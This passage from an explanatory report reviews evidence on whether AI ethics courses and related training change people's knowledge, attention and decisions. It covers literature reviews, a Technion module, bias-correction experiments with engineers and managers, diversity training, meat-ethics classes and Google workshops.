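| Producing a better system | Get the city software that misses fewer patients in the minority | Test the software |

Each outcome can occur without the next. A learner might define every term correctly and still overlook a gap in the records, or she might notice it and keep quiet because her boss wants a contract signed. Studies of AI ethics courses mostly measure the first three outcomes, and many do so only indirectly, by asking learners to rate what they know or notice. Experiments that measure decisions or code are rarer.

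### Two reviews of the research

*AI ethics education* (Wiese, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 papers published between 2018 and January 2023, selected from 2,668 records found in five databases. Eleven concerned schoolchildren and ten concerned university students. None described teaching aimed at AI experts, business leaders, policymakers or the general workforce, so the early research offers little evidence about practitioners.

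The teaching was often inventive. Pupils wrote stories about AI or sorted pasta with a decision tree, and nearly all the courses included discussion. Assessment was weaker. A fifth of the papers described no assessment, only two mentioned an exam, and only three stated learning objectives. Wiese and colleagues concluded that researchers tested students mainly to get results for publication and seldom to give students feedback.

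Wiese and colleagues were unimpressed by some of the positive results. In one course, pupils took a test of AI literacy before and after studying AI and its ethics for three months. Wiese and colleagues thought some improvement was to be expected after that long. Most courses aimed to teach ethical reasoning, but the review found it unclear whether they changed anyone's behaviour.

The second review covers January 2021 to May 2025. In *Ethics in AI Engineering Education*, Perez-Medina, Hwang and colleagues (2026) narrowed 4,031 publications to 25 studies of higher education, 11 of which took place online. Twenty studies reported substantial improvements in ethical understanding. Eleven tied their teaching to an established ethics framework, such as UNESCO's Recommendation. The review excluded teaching in organisations and bootcamps, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence on practitioners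 either.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the studies were about using AI in class, and the gains that Perez-Medina and colleagues describe include students finding a chatbot's essay feedback clear. Other studies relied on students' own assessments. In a chemical engineering course, for example, 85% of the students agreed that they now better understood how to use generative AI ethically. The review also classifies 19 of the studies as measuring behaviour, but all 25 took place in formal courses, so this can't mean behaviour at work.

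In one of the five less positive studies, by Wiese himself and a colleague, students reflected on their intuitions about an AI dilemma and then debated it. Their first intuitions changed little.

### Five hours online for graduate students

*Unpacking the role of AI ethics online education* (Usher and Barak, 2024) is one of the more informative single studies. Usher and Barak added a module on AI, lasting about five hours, to a compulsory online course in research ethics at the Technion, a technological university in Israel. Students read about ethical guidelines, choose from seven real cases, such as the misuse of data from dating sites, and write about the problems and possible solutions.

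Ninety graduate students in science and engineering answered the same questionnaire before and after the module.

| Measure | Before | After | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 12 | 6.37 | 10.26 | Knowing a concept |
| Ethical issues named per student | 1.68 | 3.08 | Noticing an issue, after a prompt |
| Solutions proposed per student | 1.01 | 1.96 | Close to saying what one would do |
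| Self-rated awareness, from 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 4.00 | None directly |

Researchers usually express such gains as *Cohen's d*, the change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. Knowledge test scores had a standard deviation of 3.27 before the module, so *d* is (10.26 − 6.37) / 3.27 = 1.19. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

The knowledge questions resemble the quizzes in many MOOCs. In one, courts use software that predicts more reoffending for some groups, and students have to identify the ethical issue this illustrates. The answer is discrimination, which a student could probably guess without taking the module.

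For the second measure, students looked at a photograph of an AI laboratory and listed the ethical issues that might arise there. Some pointed out that the lab was empty and a laptop had been left open. This task is closer to noticing a problem at work than answering a multiple-choice question is, but the students still knew to look for ethical issues. The scoring also rewarded quantity, so a student who listed four vague risks got the top score of 5, while one who explained a single serious flaw got a 2.

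Students seem to have paid more attention to the issues the module covered. Its cases highlighted the failure to tell people how a system uses their data, and the number of students who raised that problem rose from 4 to 23. Students mentioned accountability least of the ten kinds of issue. A course can therefore produce a good average gain and still leave students likely to miss one kind of issue entirely.

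Students also became somewhat more confident in identifying and solving ethical dilemmas. The paper reports effect sizes of 1.04 and 1.10 for these two ratings, but its test statistics imply about 0.4 for each. The larger figures appear to be standard deviations printed in the wrong column. The students' confidence therefore grew much less than their knowledge.

Usher and Barak acknowledge that they had no comparison group and tested students only at the end of the module. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Begins with Education*, their 2025 follow-up with Erduran, doesn't address these limitations because the researchers were studying a different question. They found that most of 95 graduate students thought universities had an essential responsibility to teach AI ethics, which is a reason to offer courses but not evidence that they work.

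### Librarians, coders and a discussion with AI agents

The study closest to the project manager's situation involved librarians and other university staff. *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes a free public course of five 90-minute meetings. A group watches short videos and discusses cases, including a child protection agency that uses software to estimate the risk to children. There is no teacher, but a facilitator keeps time. Two librarians who took the course in New York in summer 2023 ran it online that autumn for staff in Abu Dhabi.

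Participants rated their understanding of AI, not of its ethics, on a scale up to 10. The average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 in the first group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in the second, but only 12 people in the first group and 18 in the second answered both surveys. Some said they intended to give out less personal data in future. Most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate.

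The course's most promising result may be that former learners could run it. A city could copy this approach cheaply, and the project manager's colleagues could use the sessions to discuss software they were about to buy.

Abadia's online course at the University of South Australia comes closest to teaching the fifth outcome, a better system. Undergraduates who can already program use AI Fairness 360 to find and reduce age bias in a model that makes credit decisions, then discuss how much performance the model lost. They are graded on their code and a report on how they applied principles such as transparency.

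*Embedding Responsible AI in Technical Education Curriculum* (Abadia) presents its course as effective but contains no test scores, grades or survey results, and it lists the lack of formal student feedback as a limitation. Perez-Medina and colleagues nevertheless cite the course among those with the most substantial gains. Evidence would be easy to collect because the students' code already exists. Researchers could compare the error rates of the students' models for younger and older applicants with those of models built by students who hadn't taken the course.

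In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents as classmates for 45 science and engineering undergraduates, who worked in groups of three. Each group spent about an hour discussing a contact lens that records memories, an idea from the TV series *Black Mirror*. Three AI agents joined in, one focused on care for vulnerable people, one on duties and one on practicality, and a fourth chaired the discussion. Each group identified who the lens would affect, wrote imaginary product reviews from those people's points of view and then looked for problems and solutions.

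Afterwards, students rated themselves much higher on awareness of ethical issues (*d* = 1.43) and on reasoning about consequences (*d* = 1.28). Both gains are larger than the one on the Technion's knowledge test, and they took a fraction of the time. But students were rating their agreement with statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions" just after spending an hour on that task. They might have given the same answers after an hour with human classmates, but the study had no such group for comparison.

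The students' comments are more useful than the ratings. They felt less social pressure disagreeing with an agent than with a person, but complained that the agents accepted nearly everything they said. They also rated their human peers higher for contribution, diversity of views and influence. An agent that agrees too readily is a poor substitute for the colleague who would choose a different cut-off for the heart-disease letters. The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so newer ones might argue better.

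### Why the gains are hard to interpret

Self-ratings can be wrong in either direction. A learner may feel more competent because she enjoyed the course. She may also rate herself 7 before the course, because she has never heard of base rates, and 6 afterwards, because she understands more and now knows how much there is to learn.

Learners who already rate themselves highly before a course have little room to raise their scores. *Computational Thinking with Computer Vision* (2025) found no significant rise in awareness of AI ethics after an introductory computer science course, possibly because students started with high scores. This result doesn't prove that they learned nothing.

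People who take the same test twice often do better the second time, because they remember the questions or have looked up the answers. If students who hadn't yet taken the Technion's module also sat its test twice, and their average rose from 6.4 to 7.4, the module would account for about 2.9 of the 3.9 points gained by those who took it. Changing the test creates a different problem. *The World of AI* (2025) reports that first-year engineers' scores on responsibility and safeguards rose from 5.9 to 8.5, but it compares a survey before the course with evaluations of final presentations, so some of the rise may come from the change in what the teachers were marking.

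Missing answers can also inflate an average. Eight of the 26 people in the Abu Dhabi course didn't complete both surveys. If all eight had stayed at the initial average of 4.19, the final average for the whole group would have been about 5.4 instead of 5.9. Relying on volunteers is a related problem, since people who choose an ethics course probably care more about the subject than colleagues who don't.

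The best remedy for most of these problems is a randomly assigned comparison group, but only five of the 25 studies in the 2026 review had any control group. *Building research capacity in Botswana* describes one study with random assignment. In 2010, everyone on a research ethics course completed the same online modules. A randomly chosen half also received a case by email each week and individual comments on their analysis. Everyone took a test at the start and another after three months. If the group that received the cases scored higher, the cause would be the cases or the extra time and attention, rather than differences in who signed up.

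The Technion could do something similar without denying anyone the module. Around 300 students take its research ethics course each semester, so half could start with the AI module and half with another topic. Both groups would take the AI test at the midpoint.

A test at the end of a course gives little evidence of what people will remember a year later. Only three of the 88 data sources in the 2026 review's studies were follow-up surveys. Published studies may also make ethics courses in general look more effective than they are, because a lecturer whose course changed nothing has less reason to write a paper about it, and courses are often evaluated by the people who designed them.

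*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) surveyed one group of students before and after a course. It rightly treats the results as preliminary indicators of what students think they learned, not as evidence that the course caused the reported gains.

### The Defining Issues Test

Researchers in other fields have often used a standard test instead of writing their own. The best known is the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning matures in stages. In this theory, people first think mostly about their own interests, then about rules and social order, and finally about principles that a fair society could share.

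In one of the test's stories, a father considers stealing food from a rich man's warehouse to feed his starving family. Participants read 12 considerations, such as whether the community should uphold its laws, and rank the four most important. The first choice earns 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, for a total of 10 points per story and 50 across the current version's five stories. The classic score is the percentage of points that go to principled considerations, so someone who gives them 20 of the 50 points scores 40. A few considerations sound lofty but mean nothing, and are included to catch people trying to impress.

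The test measures moral judgement, which doesn't quite match any of the five outcomes. It suits AI work poorly for three reasons. First, each story states its dilemma, so the test can't show whether someone would notice one. Second, the project manager could learn to check labels and error rates, and become much better at her job, without changing how she thinks about the story of stealing food. Third, moral judgement changes slowly. A 1985 review of 55 studies, which Rest co-wrote, found that programmes shorter than about three weeks had little effect on the score. A ten-hour MOOC would probably have little effect on it either, even if it taught something useful.

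Engineering educators have written a version with technical dilemmas, the Engineering and Science Issues Test. That solves the second problem but not the first.

In the 1980s, dental schools found a better way to measure whether students notice ethical issues. Students listened to recordings of patients' visits and responded as if they were the dentist, and assessors scored which issues they noticed without being prompted. A similar test for AI ethics courses would be easy to make. Students could read a supplier's brochure and respond with a purchasing memo.

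### Ethics training in science and business

Other fields have enough studies for a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many studies into an average. In 2017 Logan Watts and colleagues combined 66 studies of ethics training in the sciences, covering 106 courses and about 10,000 participants. The average gain was roughly half a standard deviation, and courses had improved over time. A gain of that size would move a typical learner from the 50th percentile of her group to about the 69th. On the Technion's test it would be about 1.6 more correct answers, less than half the gain made by the module's students. The module might be unusually good, but a short test closely matched to the teaching also tends to show larger gains than a broad one.

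Results from business ethics courses are weaker. In 2009 Ethan Waples and colleagues combined studies of 25 business ethics programmes and found an average effect of about 0.3, which they considered minimal. This figure, though old, may be a better guide to short courses for managers than the one for scientists.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Johannes Katsarov and colleagues covered 30 studies of research integrity training. Knowledge improved most when learners worked individually and also discussed and applied ethical standards. The other outcomes studied improved most when courses involved learners emotionally in dealing with a problem, and purely intellectual discussion was less effective. These findings favour exercises such as the imaginary product reviews over lectures on principles.

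The evidence on online teaching depends on the outcome measured. *A Comparison of Online versus On-site Training in Health Research Methodology*, a randomised trial, found that both formats produced marked and similar gains in knowledge of research ethics. A second 2017 meta-analysis of the same 66 studies found that online courses worked best when they kept to rules and compliance, classroom courses were better for teaching people how to reason through a decision, and courses that combined the two did best overall. Courses were not randomly assigned to formats, however, so the combined courses may also have had more hours or better teachers.

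If the pattern holds for AI ethics, the project manager can learn the vocabulary as well from UNESCO's videos as in a lecture hall. To practise arguing about the cut-off, she would do better to find a course with live discussion or take the free one with a few colleagues.

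## Whether training changes practitioners' decisions

The project manager risks nothing by arguing about the cut-off in class. At work, the same argument might delay a contract, so a course that raises her test score may not change her decisions.

The experiments in this section test something smaller than a full course, such as a page of principles, a reminder or an hour of training, and several aren't about AI. But they all used random assignment, many participants were working developers, managers or employees, and some researchers recorded what people did as well as what they said they would do.

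### A page of principles

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and rewrote it in 2018 as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affected the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

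Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. All participants then read 11 vignettes, most based on questions programmers had posted in an online forum, and for each chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

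Among both professionals and students, the two groups' answers didn't differ significantly on any vignette. In one vignette, the developer could either copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. 84% of the professionals in each group chose to stay late.

Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an inspection.

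| | Would build the test-evading software | Unsure | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals shown the code | 21 (43%) | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals not shown it | 21 (38%) | 3 | 32 |
| Students shown the code | 5 (17%) | 1 | 23 |
| Students not shown it | 7 (21%) | 3 | 24 |

The published counts label the two actions only as A and B, but A must have been building the software, because only 16 of the 63 students chose A and all 19 who recognised the Volkswagen story declined to build the software. If the professionals saw the options in the same order, 40% of them were willing to help a company cheat a regulator.

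This result can't rule out a modest benefit from the code. With groups of this size, the figures are compatible with the code having cut the share of professionals willing to build the software by about 13 percentage points, or having raised it by about 24. The comparison also made a benefit harder to detect, because both groups had read that their employer cared about ethics and the study measured only what the ACM's text added to that.

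The study is even weaker evidence about a full course, because participants didn't practise applying the code, argue about it with a colleague or get comments on their answers. The result does count against a course that presents a list of principles and trusts learners to apply them, since the code made no visible difference even though the vignettes had already pointed out the dilemma. A code might still help a developer who has already decided to object and wants something to cite, but the study didn't test this.

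The results were more hopeful among students who recognised the Volkswagen story. None of these 19 students would build the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide better when they can connect their choice to a notorious case. That would support teaching with cases such as the Tempe crash. But this comparison wasn't randomised, and students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, which is too few to test the idea among professionals.

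### What 400 engineers built

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, examined working software rather than the intentions that vignettes record. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to build a model that predicts people's maths test performance from the kind of information found in a job application.

Most of the engineers were taking a roughly master's-level machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, and the task was graded homework. They had worked for 1.2 years on average, though 31% had been software engineers at a well-known company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged almost four years of experience.

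The data came from an international survey in which adults take a standard numeracy test, so everyone's score was on record and no manager's opinion could distort it. The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups.

| Training data | Extra help | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed sample | None | Comparison group |
| Representative sample | None | Less bias, and more effort from the engineers |
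| Skewed sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mostly because errors varied less |
| Skewed sample | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting a skewed sample | Less bias among those who understood the paper, but most didn't follow it and did worse than with the reminder alone |

The skewed sample had a realistic fault. It favours people who fit the stereotype of who is good at maths, according to the plan Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered for the experiment. If the records include few women who are good at maths, a model trained on them will learn to predict low scores for women.

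Each engineer then predicted the scores of 20,000 people outside the training data, which gave the researchers 8.2 million predictions to compare with the real scores. The researchers also included pairs of people who were identical except for gender, to see whether gender alone changed a model's prediction.

The researchers randomly varied the accuracy that students needed to pass and the extra credit they could earn. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions, and better data did most to reduce them. About a third of that benefit arose because engineers with good data worked longer and responded more to rewards. *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms* (Klein, 2020), which reports on a talk by Cowgill, describes data, effort and incentives as complements, each worth more when the others are present. If training works the same way, employers who pay for a course and then give their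 engineers poor data will waste much of the fee.

Most of the reminder's benefit came from reducing the spread of the models' errors rather than their average bias. Suppose a model predicts women's scores 10 points too low on average, and its errors otherwise have a standard deviation of 30 points. Its mean squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, is 10² + 30² = 1,000. If a reminded engineer takes more care and the standard deviation falls to 25, the mean squared error drops to 725, but the model still scores women 10 points too low on average. A later paper by some of the same researchers cites the experiment as showing that reminders are among the best ways to get engineers to improve a hiring algorithm's fairness, which seems too generous.

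The technical paper is the treatment most like teaching. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua anticipated that programmers might ignore such advice, misunderstand it or apply it wrongly, and those who received it did worse on average than those who received only the reminder. Reading the paper may have taken time they would otherwise have spent on the model, or they may have applied only part of a correction.

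Programmers who understood the paper did reduce bias. This is encouraging, but the researchers randomized only who received the paper, so those who understood it may have been better programmers anyway.

Unlike a paper, a good course could make engineers correct a skewed sample, check their work and have them try again. That is a reasonable argument for the coding exercises at Georgia Tech and the University of South Australia. But most of these engineers were in a class, with a grade at stake, and still didn't follow written advice about the task they were doing. They would face worse distractions when trying to apply a course they had finished a year earlier.

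Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that engineers who were women, members of minorities, or low scorers on a test of implicit gender bias wrote fairer code than others. This result gives little reason to expect fairer models from a course that gets learners to examine their own prejudices, though such a course may be worthwhile for other reasons. Mixed-gender teams did have an advantage, because two men's models tended to make similar mistakes, and averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled more of the errors.

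The short conference version of the study says whether the reminder and the technical paper helped but not by how much, so an employer can't use it to judge whether either is worth the money. The task also covered only one source of bias, a skewed sample, which an engineer can correct with code. The American health-care algorithm had the wrong label, and the experiment didn't test whether engineers would question a label.

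### Managers who read one article

*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) reports a related experiment that is closer to the project manager's decision about whether to buy software. In January 2020, the researchers surveyed American adults with management experience, about 500 in each of two studies. Participants read two business cases, one on using AI for hiring and one on using it for lending, and recommended whether to adopt it. At the end of each case, they learned that the algorithm treated men and women, or people of different races, unequally.

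Before deciding on the second case, a third of the managers in the first study read a *Fortune* article, which the researchers chose to represent the view that AI can't be freed of bias. Another third read a *Harvard Business Review* article with the argument that algorithms may be biased but can still be less biased than people. The rest read nothing.

The *Fortune* article lowered managers' recommendations to adopt the AI by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a typical manager from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. The *Harvard Business Review* article raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations. Readers of the *Fortune* article also thought lawsuits and bad publicity more likely, while readers of the *Harvard Business Review* article thought them less likely.

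In both cases, however, the human process that the AI would replace was even more unequal. Some managers saw those figures, some could click to see them, and some were not told about them. Managers who had read the *Fortune* article seemed less inclined to click and gave the comparison less weight. On balance, the article still discouraged adoption when managers imagined that engineers had spent six months working on the problem. Rejecting the AI would have left job applicants and borrowers with the more unequal human process.

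An AI ethics course could easily have the same effect. A learner who studies COMPAS, Amazon's hiring tool and the American health-care algorithm sees three algorithms fail and may never see how well people did the same jobs. The project manager needs to know both how many future patients the software misses in each group and how many the doctors miss now.

The researchers had picked cases in which the algorithm was the less unequal option, so their findings don't show that courses should be more positive about AI. If the human process had been fairer, the *Harvard Business Review* article would have pushed managers toward the worse choice. Each article could shift decisions in its own direction whether or not the facts supported it. A course should make decisions depend more on the facts. A researcher could test this by giving trained managers some cases where the AI is fairer and some where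 it isn't, and checking whether they can tell the difference.

In the second study, managers read an expert's report for or against the AI. Some got a plain version by a sociologist, typed in Word. Others got the same text by a physicist, typeset like a scientific paper, with the claims repeated in mathematical notation. The scientific version contained no new argument, but it lowered recommendations by a further 0.21 standard deviations when the report was critical and raised them by 0.27 when it was favourable.

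The researchers changed the author, the typesetting and the notation together, so it is unclear which of these impressed the managers. The result is still a good reason to teach non-programmers a little arithmetic. A manager who has worked through the loan table knows that the formula for a false positive rate is only a fraction and can ask for the counts behind it.

Cowgill and colleagues found that short teaching material can influence a decision, but they couldn't tell how long the influence lasts. The managers in the study made hypothetical decisions minutes after reading the material. Fewer than half of them said they worked, or might work, in a role that involves such decisions.

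### An hour of training at a large company

In *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment that followed employees of a large global organisation for months. The organisation invited 10,983 salaried employees to take a voluntary online diversity course. The 3,016 who began it came from 63 countries and typically spent 68 minutes on it.

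Researchers randomly assigned participants to training on stereotypes or to similar-looking training on active listening and psychological safety (whether people feel safe to speak up). The stereotype group learned how stereotyping works, took a test of their own associations between gender and careers, and practised responding to workplace scenarios.

At the end of the training, the trained employees expressed more support for women and were more willing to admit that they were as biased as other people. They also scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a measure much like a vignette study, which asked what they would do in realistic workplace situations. The company then sent out three requests with no obvious link to the training.

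| What the company asked employees to do | When | Effect among all employees | Where an effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite up to five colleagues for coffee and informal mentoring | 3 weeks after enrolment closed | No more women invited | Women in the United States invited more women |
| Nominate a colleague for excellence | 3 weeks later | No more women nominated | A weak sign among US employees |
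| Spend 15 minutes on the phone with a new male or female employee | 14 weeks after enrolment closed | No significant change | Women favoured female newcomers |

The training improved employees' intentions but hardly changed behaviour across the whole workforce, so studies of AI ethics that rely on vignettes may not show how people will act at work. The employees answered the survey straight after the training, when, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, they could probably guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

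The main exception was among women in the United States, where the training led to roughly one additional invitation to a woman for every five women trained. Further analysis suggested that the trained women were mostly seeking advice from senior colleagues of either sex. That may have helped their careers, but companies usually hope such training will change other people's behaviour. The training also led US employees to nominate slightly more colleagues from racial minorities for excellence, an effect that came from minority employees themselves. Looking at many subgroups makes it more likely that one will show an effect by chance. The British Psychological Society called the results "mixed at best" and doubted even some of the positive ones.

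This training has much the same format as a short AI ethics course for staff, but the outcomes are less comparable. Inviting a woman for coffee is a rather indirect result of learning about stereotypes, whereas an AI course can teach the act an employer wants, such as asking a supplier for error rates by group. That might make behavior easier to change. But change might also be harder after an AI course, because a project manager can't cancel a purchase by herself, while employees could invite anybody they liked without permission.

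### A class that changed what students ate

Until recently there was hardly any evidence on whether ethics classes change behaviour. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on donations to student charities. The four sources suggested no overall effect but were too few to settle the matter.

In an experiment by the philosophers Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes were assigned to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Students read an article, could watch a short video and joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined nearly 14,000 anonymised meal-card purchases without telling the students, according to Scientific American.

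Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports that among students who had discussed meat, its share of meal-plan spending fell from 52% to 45%, with no sign of a rebound during the two months of data. An hour or two of ethics had changed what they bought. The evidence came from receipts rather than students' own accounts, which they might have adjusted to please the lecturer.

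In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism, and half also saw a video with footage from factory farms. Meat purchases fell again, but the purchase data covered only 113 students, according to Faunalytics' summary.

Students could also pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did. The share ranged from 0% in one discussion group to 81% in another, and the teaching assistants suspected social pressure. People who take a self-paced course alone don't face that pressure.

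The researchers chose meat partly because purchases are easy to measure and because the ethics literature largely agrees that eating less of it is good. Few questions in AI ethics meet both conditions. For example, experts don't agree on the right cut-off for the heart-disease letters, so a record of the project manager's choice couldn't show whether it was correct.

Lunch is also unusually easy to change. A student can act on the argument the same day, alone and with little effort, by ordering something else. Asking a supplier for test results by group is similar, since it takes one email and needs nobody's approval. Refusing to buy the software is much harder. A short course probably has a better chance of changing the easier decisions, and naming the specific action might help.

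### Seventy workshops at Google

Workplace training can deal with each learner's own project, which a public course can't. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 70 ethics workshops for about 1,000 people on engineering teams at Google between 2019 and 2025.

Teams volunteered, usually because a lead or product manager was interested. The facilitators first talked to that person and wrote a future scenario in which the team's technology raises ethical problems. In a one- or two-day workshop, participants played users, regulators or people trying to misuse the product. They then discussed whose interests were at stake and what they were responsible for. Finally, they wrote "Responsibility Objectives", which committed the team to a particular investigation, design change or review.

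The researchers reviewed notes, worksheets and interviews and identified 24 ways workshops go wrong, some of which are directly relevant to university courses.

Earlier teaching sometimes made participants more sceptical of ethics. Those who had taken a philosophy course or abstract corporate ethics training often doubted that philosophy was relevant to their work. Others had just been through mandatory ethics training, or a review whose advice they couldn't apply, and arrived expecting ethics to hinder their work. The facilitators found that words like "deontology" alienated engineers, so they switched to plain language.

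Facilitators quickly lost a team's confidence if they got the technology wrong. In one workshop, the lead facilitator misdescribed a system to the engineers who ran it, and several of them visibly withdrew. They joined in again after a colleague with more technical knowledge admitted the error and explained why the ethical point still held. According to the interviews, a workshop's success depended most on fitting the scenario to the team's project. An online course with thousands of learners can do this only by asking them to bring their own cases.

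Workshops that ended in a general discussion usually had little lasting effect. When teams put their objectives into the planning documents they already used, they kept discussing the workshop's subject in later project meetings. The project manager could do the same after any course by adding one question to the city's purchasing form.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence and call their findings hypotheses. They had no comparison group or formal measure of outcomes, and they didn't systematically check whether teams carried out their objectives. Only willing teams took part. The facilitators were in effect judging their own programme. All seven authors worked at Google during at least part of the research, and three own shares in its parent company, Alphabet. A company's staff have little motive to invent failures, so the list of what goes wrong is probably more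 reliable than the claim that good workshops have lasting effects.

### Time, incentives and authority

A widely used psychological model of behavior change is useful for interpreting these results. In this model, people need the capability, motivation and opportunity to do something. *Behavior Matters* (Dong, Patil and colleagues, 2024) applies this and similar models to data science. An ethics course mainly supplies capability and perhaps some motivation, while opportunity depends largely on the employer.

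Whether practitioners apply their training depends partly on how much time they have. Google teams under pressure to deliver treated ethical questions as a luxury, and teams close to a major launch tended to postpone taking part, though that is when a fault in the product matters most. The bootcamp engineers put more hours into their models when the data made the work worthwhile. An employee who has to check error rates in her spare time will probably do it less thoroughly, even if her course was good.

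Incentives can also encourage changes that don't make decisions fairer. In the experiment with managers, the wish to abandon AI was associated with fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Human decisions are harder to audit than an algorithm's, so a company that returns to human decision-making may lower its legal risk without treating anyone more fairly. A course that dwells on legal danger could encourage companies to do this.

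The authority to act on ethical problems is the hardest thing for training to provide. Some Google engineers, when asked an ethical question, said it was a matter for the policy or legal team. In a large company this is often true, and an engineer who has learned to spot a problem may still have no power to fix it. But the answer is sometimes an excuse, and the facilitators count it as a failure.

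Hierarchy can keep junior staff from speaking up even in ethics training. In one workshop, a senior manager spoke first and used ethical considerations to justify decisions the team had already made, while the junior engineers said almost nothing. The facilitators then had everyone write down answers before speaking and invited the junior staff by name to contribute. By the afternoon, the junior engineers knew little more about ethics, but they had a safe way to use what they knew and were challenging the manager's earlier points.

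According to McNamara and colleagues, Volkswagen engineers raised objections to the test-evading software with management but didn't go to the authorities, and the cars went on sale. By 2017 the scandal had cost the company $30 billion, and researchers estimated that the extra pollution had caused 59 early deaths in the United States. The engineers had noticed the problem and spoken up, which is all that most ethics courses try to teach. They may also have needed someone outside their chain of command to tell, and protection if they did. Lange and colleagues likewise accept that no workshop can resolve a conflict between a company's commercial interests and the public's.

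Dong and colleagues propose relying less on what people remember from a course and more on timely prompts in the software that data scientists use every day. For example, the software could ask someone to check that a chart conveys the right message before publishing it. They compare purely technical fixes to making safer cigarettes instead of helping people quit. Their proposal does not include a trial showing that such prompts work.

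In the bootcamp experiment, a general reminder about bias made models more accurate but did little to reduce the bias, so a prompt should probably request a specific check, such as comparing the average error for men and for women. People also learn to click through messages they see every day. A required field for error rates by group on the city's purchasing form would be harder to ignore, and the project manager wouldn't need courage to ask for the figures, because the form would require them. She would still need enough training to understand the supplier's answer.

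### When an agent writes the code

The engineers in the 2019 experiment built their own models. Coding agents now write much of the code, so the results may not apply today.

The technical paper on skewed samples might have much more effect today. Most engineers didn't follow it, but a coding agent can read it in seconds and apply the method if told to. The agent might also apply the correction badly, or to data that didn't need it, and an engineer who never understood the paper would have trouble noticing. The link between good data and effort may weaken too, since a poor dataset doesn't reduce an agent's effort, although it might discourage the person who checks the agent's work.

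The engineer now makes most of her decisions before and after the coding. She specifies what the model should predict, points out who may be missing from the data, and decides which tests the model must pass before anyone uses it. The project manager makes similar decisions when she buys software. Courses that teach people to question a label and read error rates by group may therefore stay useful longer than courses that teach them to program a correction by hand.

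Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with the same agent for everyone. They could randomly offer half of the engineers a full ethics course, wait three months, and then give them all a skewed dataset without mentioning bias. They could then compare the two groups' models on predictions for 20,000 people to see whether the course made a difference.
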